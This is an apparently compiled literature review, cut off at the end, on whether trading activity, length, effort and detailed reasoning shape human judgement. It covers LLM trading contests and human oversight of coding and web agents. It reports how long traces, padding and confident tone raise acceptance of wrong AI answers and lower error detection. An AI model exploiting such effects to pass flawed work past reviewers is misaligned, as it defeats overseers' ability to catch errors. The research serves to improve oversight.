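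The active households' returns before costs were no higher than other households' and not much lower, but trading costs reduced what they kept. High turnover therefore went with poor results but was little evidence of skill at picking shares. Barber and Odean attribute the trading to overconfidence. Other economists have since reproduced the pattern with a model of rational households, so the data aren't enough to establish why people traded so much. Because households chose their own turnover, the comparison also can't be used to work out exactly what a given household would have earned by trading less.

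### AI models trading live

In October and November 2025, the AI research company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. The models received the same prompt and market data and traded for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that by the end Qwen3 Max had gained $2,232 and DeepSeek $489, while Claude Sonnet had lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and ChatGPT $6,267.

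Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38. Counts for the two winners are harder to find, but Liana (2025), on a software vendor's blog, puts them at just over 40 each. Of these four models, Gemini traded the most and did worst, but Claude, which traded the least, also lost almost a third of its money.

Gemini made more trades than Qwen, but Qwen, the winner, paid the most in trading fees, at $1,654 compared with Gemini's $1,331. Qwen's trades were much larger, so it paid around $40 a trade, while Gemini paid under $6. Whether the busier of the two won therefore depends on whether activity is measured by fees or by number of trades. Fees account for less than a quarter of Gemini's loss, so most of it came from bad trades.

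Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that fees had been a bigger problem during development, when the models took many tiny gains that fees wiped out. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer and larger trades, so the trade counts from the contest partly reflect Nof1's instructions. The counts also leave out most of what the models did. In one case, Claude bought bitcoin and then considered its position 443 times in under 16 hours, deciding each time to hold, until the price reached its target. A client who counted trades would see only one purchase and one sale, but the log also records the decisions to hold, which are what Dow and Gorton meant by "actively doing nothing".

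With six models and one short contest, luck could explain much of the result. On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money, but within a week they had lost most of the gain. *Zero alpha* (2025) simulated a trader that bought and sold the same assets at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. This random trader matched the best model's mid-contest profit in about 10% of cases. With six such traders acting independently, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

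HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a longer trial, in which ten models traded currencies, a share index and precious metals for six weeks, each starting with $100,000. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades. DeepSeek had the largest loss, 15.1%, and Claude also lost substantially. Grok made only about 200 trades. Qwen, Kimi and Seed made between 500 and 800 and had the highest returns, with Qwen gaining 9.9%. Ten accounts in one six-week market can't establish that moderate activity is best. Results can also vary widely when only the model changes. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live benchmark for shares and cryptocurrency, one trading agent lost 38.72% on Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.91% with Gemini-2.0-Flash.

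### Two larger fleets

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two much larger groups of agents, which their own company operated. In the first, 3,505 agents traded customers' real money in 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days. They made about 300,000 transactions, and the median account ended with 49% of its starting value. Each swap cost 2.3%, so an agent that swapped its whole balance 30 times would have lost half of it even if prices had never moved. But the agents were trading in a contest that periodically eliminated the weakest currency, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from trading too often.

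Thousands of agents provide less evidence than one might expect. All of them used the same model, and on one day 1,544 of them bought the same currency within an hour. Many of their results were therefore closer to repeats of a single bet than to separate tests of whether more activity helps.

The second group began trading derivatives in June 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over about seven weeks these agents lost $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 without fees. Unlike Barber and Odean's households, they lost money even before costs. Positions held for less than an hour returned −0.15%, and those held for a day or more returned 0.23%.

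Customers could set how often their agent traded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some agents followed a momentum strategy, buying what had been rising and selling what had been falling. On the highest setting, these agents held about 11% of all positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because losses have nearly used up the money behind it. Momentum agents on lower settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations. The setting itself may not be the cause, because customers who wanted the most trading may also have asked for more risk in other ways.

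Barton and colleagues also tried to get the agents to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents wrote this down 45% of the time but still took positions of the same size. Trades with the calculation ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those without it. The researchers think agents tended to write it when they already intended an aggressive trade. An overseer reading the trace could easily have taken the extra paragraph as a sign of care.

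### Whether clients reward turnover

Automated tests scored the coding runs and market prices determined how the trades turned out, so none of these records includes what an overseer believed about the agents. The households in Barber and Odean's study traded their own money and had no client to impress. The customers in Barton and colleagues' study chose how often their agents would trade, but we can't tell from that choice whether they thought a busier agent was more competent.

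Testing Trueman's model, in which investors take frequent trading as a sign of ability, therefore requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers could compare how much money investors moved into and out of funds whose managers had the same returns, fees and risk but different turnover. If the managers who traded more attracted more money, their clients would be rewarding activity itself.

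## Experiments on how people judge quantity, effort and length

Investors who sent more money to busier fund managers might have had good reasons, because in Trueman's model frequent traders are slightly more likely to be skilled. An experiment can rule out such reasons by changing how much work people see, or how much effort they think went into it, while keeping the work itself the same. Psychologists ran such experiments on human work long before people supervised AI agents.

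### A taller pile and a longer preparation

Josephs, Giesler and Silvera (1994), in *Judgment by Quantity*, asked people to cross out every letter c in a set of paragraphs, and stopped everyone after the fifth. Participants then put their finished pages in an outbox. For some of them, the researchers had attached the pages to journals, which made the pile much taller. According to Bell, in *Can Irrelevant Quantity Information Influence Judgments of Productivity?*, these people rated their own productivity higher. They had just done the work themselves, so they hardly needed the pile to judge how much they had done. A later experiment in the series found the effect only when participants could see the pile as they made the judgement.

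Chinander and Schweitzer (2003), in *The input bias*, studied how people judge others' work. They recorded two short student talks, one about electronic ink and one about optical switches, and showed both to 83 students. Before each talk, the students read how long the speaker had prepared. Half read 8 hours and 34 minutes for the first talk and 37 minutes for the second, and the other half read the reverse. In a further study, 63 students learned the preparation time only after watching the talk on electronic ink. The ratings are averages of answers to five questions on a ten-point scale.

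| Talk | Rating after "long preparation" | Rating after "short preparation" |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic ink, told before watching | 7.11 | 5.86 |
| Optical switches, told before watching | 7.38 | 6.62 |
| Electronic ink, told after watching | 7.65 | 6.21 |

The last row matters because people who expect a good talk may notice its better parts, but these students learned the preparation time only after they had seen everything. It still changed their ratings. In the first study, 77% of the students thought that preparation time should not affect their ratings, but they rated the electronic ink talk 7.23 when told the preparation was long and 5.77 when told it was short. The difference for the other talk was small enough to be chance.

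One could defend the students because preparation time is some evidence of how well a speaker knows the subject, and the speaker's knowledge was one of the five questions. The tasters in an experiment by Chinander and Schweitzer are harder to defend. Sixty people tasted two kinds of fudge and were told that one came from "very expensive" machinery. On a scale from 1 (fudge A is much better) to 7 (fudge B is much better), the average was 3.43 when A was said to come from the expensive machine and 5.00 when B was. Fifty of the 60 tasters said the machine's cost should not matter.

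Chinander and Schweitzer then found a limit to the effect with iced tea. They sweetened both teas for half of 160 participants and added salt and lime juice to both for the other half. Describing the machinery for one tea as expensive shifted people's preference towards it when both teas were pleasant, but made no reliable difference when both were foul. Chinander and Schweitzer think that a very bad result makes people stop and think. The purchasing manager has no such prompt to question the supplier report with the misread requirement, since every page of it reads well.

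In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger and colleagues (2004) gave that name to the use of effort as a sign of quality. In one of their experiments, people rated a poem higher when they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than 4. Ziano and colleagues (2023) repeated two of the original experiments with mixed results, so the effect may be weaker or less general than the first papers suggest. Chinander and Schweitzer's samples were also fairly small.

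Watching effort happen can impress people in another way. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built simulated travel and dating websites, some of which displayed their work while visitors waited. People sometimes preferred these sites to ones that returned identical results instantly. Part of the reason seemed to be reciprocity, a feeling that the site had gone to some trouble for them. People can feel this without believing the results are better, so telling users that effort proves nothing might not remove the effect. Many AI agents also list their searches on screen as they work.

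Chinander and Schweitzer recommend that managers judge important work without knowing what went into it. In the supplier search, whoever decides whether the three firms qualify would not see the figure of 400 tool calls. They also suspect that asking people to justify their judgements could lead them to give hours and costs more weight, because these are easy to cite as reasons.

### Reviews padded to nearly three times their length

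Of these experiments, one on padded peer reviews comes closest to testing padded agent reports. Scientists review the papers submitted to a conference, and organisers sometimes ask people to rate those reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding length without useful content raises the ratings. They took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and lengthened each by hand, from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated section headings as opening sentences, copied the summary into other sections, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and pasted in the reviewed paper's abstract.

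In a randomized experiment, 458 experienced reviewers each rated either the short or the long version of one review, which they received along with the paper it was about. The short versions scored 3.73 out of 7 on average and the long ones 4.29. In a comparison of random ratings of the two versions of the same review, the long version scores higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If length had no effect, this would be 50%.

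The evaluators also rated each review on four criteria, each on a five-point scale. Padding raised the rating for coverage, meaning whether the review dealt with everything it should, by 0.83 points. A review with text in every box looks complete, even if half of that text is copied from the paper's abstract. Ratings rose much less for constructiveness (0.37), support for the reviewer's claims (0.31) and understanding of the paper (0.25).

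An extra half point from padding is enough to make a review score higher than a plain one that deserved a slightly better score. But the evaluators were volunteers whose ratings had no consequences, and Goldberg and colleagues accept that people may take more care when a rating decides an award.

Length looks even more important in comparisons of ordinary reviews. In *WarrantScore*, Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of reviews that people had rated. In a set of 50, word count had a correlation of 0.77 with ratings of how well the reviewer backed up claims. In a set of 509, it had a correlation of 0.33 with ratings of objectivity. The share of claims for which the reviewer gave any evidence was more weakly correlated with both ratings, at 0.45 and 0.10. Longer reviews surely deserve some of their higher ratings, since backing up a claim takes words. Goldberg and colleagues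 cite earlier work in which journal articles with longer reviews later received more citations, so a long review may sometimes be a sign of careful reading. Their own experiment establishes only that raters would give longer reviews some of this credit even if it were undeserved.

### Longer explanations of AI answers

Quality ratings don't show whether length makes people worse at noticing errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, could test this because they knew which answers were wrong. They gave 179 people 40 questions each, with an AI model's answer to each question, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice, taken from school and professional exams, and others were trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, none of which is recent.

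Each answer came in one of three lengths. The simplest version was a sentence of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The short version added a brief reason and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. The long version had a median of 64 to 115 words. The researchers also varied whether the answer was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still in answers with long explanations. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with the Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. It was over 100 for short explanations versus none, and 25 for long versus short.

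The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That chance was 0.57 for bare answers and 0.54 for long explanations, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference by about four to one. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers far better, at 0.75 to 0.78.

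In signal detection theory, this would be a shift in the criterion with little change in sensitivity, much like the difference between Anna and Ben in the earlier example. The invented overseer below can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, much like the participants, and becomes more lenient when the explanations are longer.

| Answers | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones accepted | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
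|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 46 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| With long explanations | 66 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If most answers were right, that leniency would raise the percentage of correct decisions, as it did for Ben, but the overseer would still accept 20 more of every 100 wrong answers. The participants stated probabilities rather than accepting or rejecting answers, so the shift would affect decisions only if people kept the same cut-off for accepting an answer.

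Mixing long and short reports also makes flawed ones harder to detect. Suppose an overseer has a d' of 1.0 within each length, but length makes a report seem less suspect by one standard deviation. If half the reports are long for no good reason, a flawed long report will often look as safe as a sound short one, and the overseer's d' across all the reports falls to about 0.9. This drop would not occur if all the reports were long.

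In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the model wrote a new explanation for each version, so the long ones contained more reasons as well as more words. The extra reasons didn't help the participants, who mostly lacked the knowledge to judge them. When they chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions after seeing the AI's, they did no better than the AI. The researchers conclude that participants read superficially and took length as a cue. But participants could also have read every word and found the explanations plausible because they knew little about the subject.

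### Three lines of reasoning no better than one

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* reached a different result with a larger sample of 752 people. Participants acted as hiring managers and predicted which candidates a company would hire. For each candidate, they made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Each correct decision earned them 7.5 cents. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single line of reasoning and one saw three lines that all led to the same recommendation.

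For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had information on each candidate's education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality, the most important of the three factors, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this score.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, participant knows more | Accuracy gained from knowing more |
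|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

In the second half, when participants had good grounds to overrule the AI, showing some reasoning raised agreement with it by about four points, and participants benefited less from what they alone knew. Tripling the amount of reasoning added almost nothing to agreement. The researchers found this surprising because earlier work on persuasion had generally found that more elaborate arguments persuade better.

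Neither the extra words nor the extra reasons made a clear difference. But the reasoning appeared on screen at 1,200 words a minute, much faster than most people read, so some participants may have taken in little more of the extensive version than of the brief one.

### False trust and arguments on both sides

People could also agree more often with an AI because its reasoning helps them recognise good answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to separate help from persuasion. They used problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges and recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, of which four were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers define false trust as

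false trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct)

There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace from the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The last two columns below give d' and c, calculated from the acceptance rates.

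| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

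In Palod and colleagues' experiment, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, and the full trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as arguments on both sides did. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, and that only two-sided arguments help people judge correctness. The main difference between the full trace and the two-sided arguments was that people who read the trace became more willing to accept any answer, while those who read both sides stayed about as strict as people who saw no explanation.

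The formula can also hide how often people accept wrong answers, which is what an overseer most wants to know. People who read only the argument for an answer accepted 58% of the wrong answers, more than any other group. Their false trust was still lower than that of people who saw no explanation, because they also accepted many more right answers. False trust also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If one answer in ten were wrong and people accepted answers at the same rates, false trust would be about 9% with no explanation and 7% with either the full trace or both sides.

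The difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is only seven judgements, which could easily be chance, because only about 100 wrong answers were judged in each group. Showing both sides looks promising but needs a larger test.

Participants who found a full trace helpful judged the answer correctly less often than those who found it unhelpful (56% versus 67%), and they accepted the answer more often (87% versus 36%). The wrong answers may have come with more confusing traces. If so, the confusion in an unedited trace is a useful warning to readers, and a tidy summary could remove it.

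A larger experiment supports the distinction between text that reassures and text that people can check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with AI answers. They varied whether each answer came with links to sources and whether it came with an explanation, but not the explanation's length. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Extra text can therefore make an error easier to catch if it contradicts itself or links to a source that contradicts it.

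### Which of two answers people prefer

Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, and use the choices to rank or train models. Verbosity bias, a preference for the longer of two equally good answers, would then affect both the ratings and the models trained on them. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected such choices for 30 models in ten Indian languages in *PARIKSHA*. Three native speakers judged each of 21,690 pairs and could call a tie.

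The longer answer won slightly more often than the shorter one. The advantage grew with the difference in length, but shrank once the difference passed 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, since many of the models were weak in these languages. An AI judge that rated the same pairs preferred longer answers slightly less strongly than the people did.

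The quality of these answers was not held constant, so the preference for longer ones may be partly or wholly justified. Looking through some of the answers, the researchers found that people liked good formatting, everyday language and explanations with examples, and including examples makes an answer longer. The padded peer reviews give some reason to think people would prefer longer answers even if the extra words were useless, but those evaluators rated one review at a time instead of comparing longer and shorter versions.

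Even a slight preference for longer answers could have a large effect in training, because a model can easily lengthen all its answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people's preference for detailed explanations is one reason models write explanations that sound more confident than their internal probabilities justify.

Some rankings try to correct for length. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, has published versions of its leaderboard that adjust for length and formatting. Adjustments of this kind add length to the statistical model that turns votes into scores. In simplified form,

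log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

The votes determine β, and the more voters favour length, the larger it is. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If A's greater length accounts for 0.25 of that, the remaining 0.16 means A would win 54% of votes at equal length.

The adjustment can remove too much. If better models write longer answers because they have more to explain, β will include some of their real advantage. The votes can't show how much of the preference is bias, for the same reason that the correlations between the length and ratings of peer reviews can't.

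### Why the results differ

These experiments changed different things, and by different amounts.

| What people judged | What increased | New content? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded talks | Stated preparation, from 37 minutes to over 8 hours | No | Ratings rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points out of 10 |
| Peer reviews | Average length, from 268 to 755 words | No | Ratings rose by 0.56 points out of 7 |
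| AI answers to quiz questions | Explanation, from none to about 100 words | Yes | Confidence rose, discrimination did not |
| AI hiring advice | Reasoning, from one line to three | Yes | No clear change in agreement |

The hiring experiment and the quiz experiment conflict less than they seem to. In both, giving some explanation had a clear effect. The quiz experiment also had stronger evidence for an effect from adding a short explanation than from lengthening it. Most of the persuasive effect may come from the first few sentences. The peer reviews don't fit this pattern, because they were already 268 words long and still gained from another 500.

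However, reviewers and hiring managers were answering different kinds of question. Someone rating a review is partly judging how thorough it is, and length looks like evidence of thoroughness. A hiring manager has to say yes or no to one candidate, and a third argument for the same answer may add little. The purchasing manager has to make both kinds of judgement. A 30-page report might easily persuade her that the agent searched thoroughly, but do less to persuade her that a particular firm makes its film in the EU.

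A yes-or-no decision can also hide a change in confidence. Two extra lines of reasoning might make someone 80% sure of a recommendation instead of 70% without changing their decision. The hiring experiment would have missed that change, though the quiz experiment would have recorded it. In the first half of the hiring experiment, participants already agreed with the AI in nearly nine decisions out of ten when it showed no reasoning, so agreement had little room to increase.

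The hiring managers also made their own decision before seeing the AI's, and they earned money for being right. Steyvers and colleagues paid a flat fee, and their participants read the AI's answer before forming a view. Either difference could explain why length mattered in one experiment and not in the other, but no experiment here varied both the stakes and the length. Paying for accuracy is unlikely to be enough to remove the effect of length. Palod and colleagues also paid for correct judgements, and people who saw the full trace still accepted more answers than those who saw the summary, though the two differed in wording as well as length.

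Expertise did not clearly protect people from being misled. The people who rated padded reviews had all reviewed for the same conference. The 124 in the more senior job of overseeing other reviewers scored the long versions 0.39 points higher, compared with 0.58 for the rest, but the group was too small to establish a difference. In the quiz experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at spotting the AI's mistakes in it.

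People may not discount padding even when they recognise it. The repeated headings and copied abstract were easy to notice, and the evaluators had the paper in front of them. They may have noticed the repetition and forgiven it, or skimmed the review and come away thinking it was complete. Readers who compare two answers side by side are more likely to see that one is merely longer, which could be another reason why the preference in the Indian-language comparisons weakened at the largest differences.

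Most of these experiments measured what people thought of the work rather than how well they checked it, and one can change without the other. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation, with the reasoning behind it. They wrote some of the reasoning in a confident tone without making it longer. The confident tone cut the odds that people reported an error by nearly 40% compared with a neutral tone, but left their stated trust unchanged. The estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so people may have become more lenient rather than worse at spotting errors. A researcher who asked only about trust would have missed either change. Similarly, the hiring experiment doesn't show whether longer reasoning makes people check less carefully.

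Park and colleagues also planted three kinds of error in the reasoning. People reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound. The supplier report has a missing step, since the agent never looked up where the factories are, yet its 30 pages could all be consistent with one another.

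## Experiments on people who monitor automation and AI agents

Since the 1990s, psychologists who study pilots have directly measured how people check automation. They give people an automated aid in a flight simulator, make the aid fail at chosen moments and count how often people notice. In some of these experiments, people checked less even though they didn't think very highly of the aid. If an agent's activity has a similar effect, people could miss errors even when the activity doesn't make them think more highly of the agent.

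### An aid that missed six events

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 80 students flying a simulated aircraft, half of whom had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended responses. The students had to follow a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and press other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed results.

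Each student faced 100 events over eight short flights. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong recommendation on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
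| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with a wrong recommendation | 3.9 recommendations followed | No recommendations to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

Psychologists call a missed event of this kind an error of omission, and following a wrong recommendation an error of commission. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students with only the instruments missed 3%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited the gap as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, because it was right so often. Someone who judged the aid by total performance would want to keep it, and might never learn that people had become much worse at noticing the events it didn't announce.

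On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. In a survey of trust, they would have appeared healthily sceptical. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong recommendations tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). But the number they followed was more closely related to whether they felt the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map (0.66).

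Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's recommendations, others were told that they had to, and some also heard an explanation of the two kinds of error. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on screen with every recommendation. Having a partner, being told to check and seeing the prompt made no reliable difference. Students who heard the explanation followed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 without it, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second person in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so a partner with no other task might have helped more.

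People who get a wrong recommendation at least know which gauge to look at. They get no such cue when the aid misses an event, which may be why the explanation helped with one kind of error and not the other. The misread requirement in the supplier report gives no cue either. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, although errors that look like over-reliance have several causes and training addresses only some of them.

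### Steady reliability and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel over four half-hour sessions, while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed.

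In a second experiment, people's only task was to watch for malfunctions. They noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability was constant. Constant reliability made people complacent only when they also had other tasks.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explains missed automation failures by how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people check the automated one less often than those they must do themselves. Much of this is sensible, since nobody can watch everything and the automation has usually been right. It becomes complacency when people check too seldom to catch failures. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

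More output from an agent could weaken checking in the same way. The manager has to divide her attention between her other work and the agent's thirty pages and 400 tool calls, and also among the pages themselves. She might check each supplier less carefully, for the reason given in the calculation of the review hour, without thinking any better of the agent. A long report can also contain many correct details in a row, which may make her less vigilant, much as steady reliability did in the simulator.

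That is an extrapolation, though. The flight experiments added competing tasks that were separate from the automation, rather than making the automation itself busier. A manager with one report to read and no other work might do as well as the people who only had to watch for malfunctions. But a few gauges fit on one screen and a 30-page report does not, so the report's length alone could divide her attention.

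### Code that passed its checks

Recent experiments with language models have found similar lapses in people who review an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, and in two it failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to get the code through the checks before handing it in, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

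Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had not, so confidence was almost useless for detecting mistakes.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and the defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. But a charge with an equal refund should come to zero, and anyone who tried that would see the error. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

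| What participants did | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects by less direct routes. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Almost everyone did some checking, but often only by rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. Counting an overseer's checks could therefore be as misleading as counting an agent's tool calls. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish people who fixed a defect from people who missed it. Those who fixed it spent more of their time not typing (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though they must have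 spent some of that time on the repair itself.

Participants who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers), although only six were beginners and only seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This resembles the flight experiment, in which people stayed more alert to a system whose reliability kept changing. But only six people provided the 11 cases, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of participants finding the defect.

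Participants also improved from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw which of their solutions were wrong. This feedback could be a useful remedy, but every participant received it, so practice may explain the improvement.

Some of what looks like complacency may be a reasonable decision to save effort. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high. In interviews with 12 other people before the experiment, several described checking less when they were short of time or the work didn't matter much. Others didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong.

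### Three studies of a web agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied overseers who had far more to read than the single function the coding agent produced. The study used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows a detailed trace of its actions. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, each of 12 people ran three tasks at the same time. They asked the agent to put a pizza in a shopping cart, to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of 12 at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed,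 but none of them reached the right answer.

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace could be wordy or repetitive. The study can't establish whether they missed errors because there was too much to read, since everyone saw the same kind of trace while dividing their attention among three tasks. Some participants ignored problems they had seen. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

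The second study tested three ways of condensing the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification display had a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available beside them. Twelve people, including eight from the first study, used each display to judge three answers, two of which were wrong.

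| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

People using the specification display judged both wrong and right answers most accurately, so they were not simply more likely to reject answers. They also spent the most time on wrong answers, so the display did not help by saving time. However, each display had its own set of tasks, and an easier set could explain the advantage. The gap between 39% and 65% is six judgements.

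People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which gave the process the most prominence, was the worst at exposing errors. A flowchart of the supplier search would look reasonable too, because every step after the misreading was sensible. A specification display might show the manager, under "assumptions", that the agent took production in the EU to mean a registered office there. But the researchers wrote these lists of assumptions by hand, and an agent may leave out an assumption it does not realise it has made.

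Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also asked eight of the 12 participants which display would best help them check an answer. On average, these eight ranked the full trace first, although it was the least liked display among all 12 participants. People seem to believe that more detail makes checking easier, even when they find it tiresome to read. The study did not test whether they were right, since nobody had to judge an answer from the full trace alone.

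An overseer can also find a process reasonable because it matches what they would have done. One participant said they checked the AI's work when its approach differed from their own. That check works badly when the person and the AI make the same mistake. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it erred in the same direction as their own. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer, as the hiring managers did in the earlier experiment, may therefore offer only partial protection.

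### Faster, no more accurate and more confident

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist and the list of assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced which tasks went with which interface. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages and averages.

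| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
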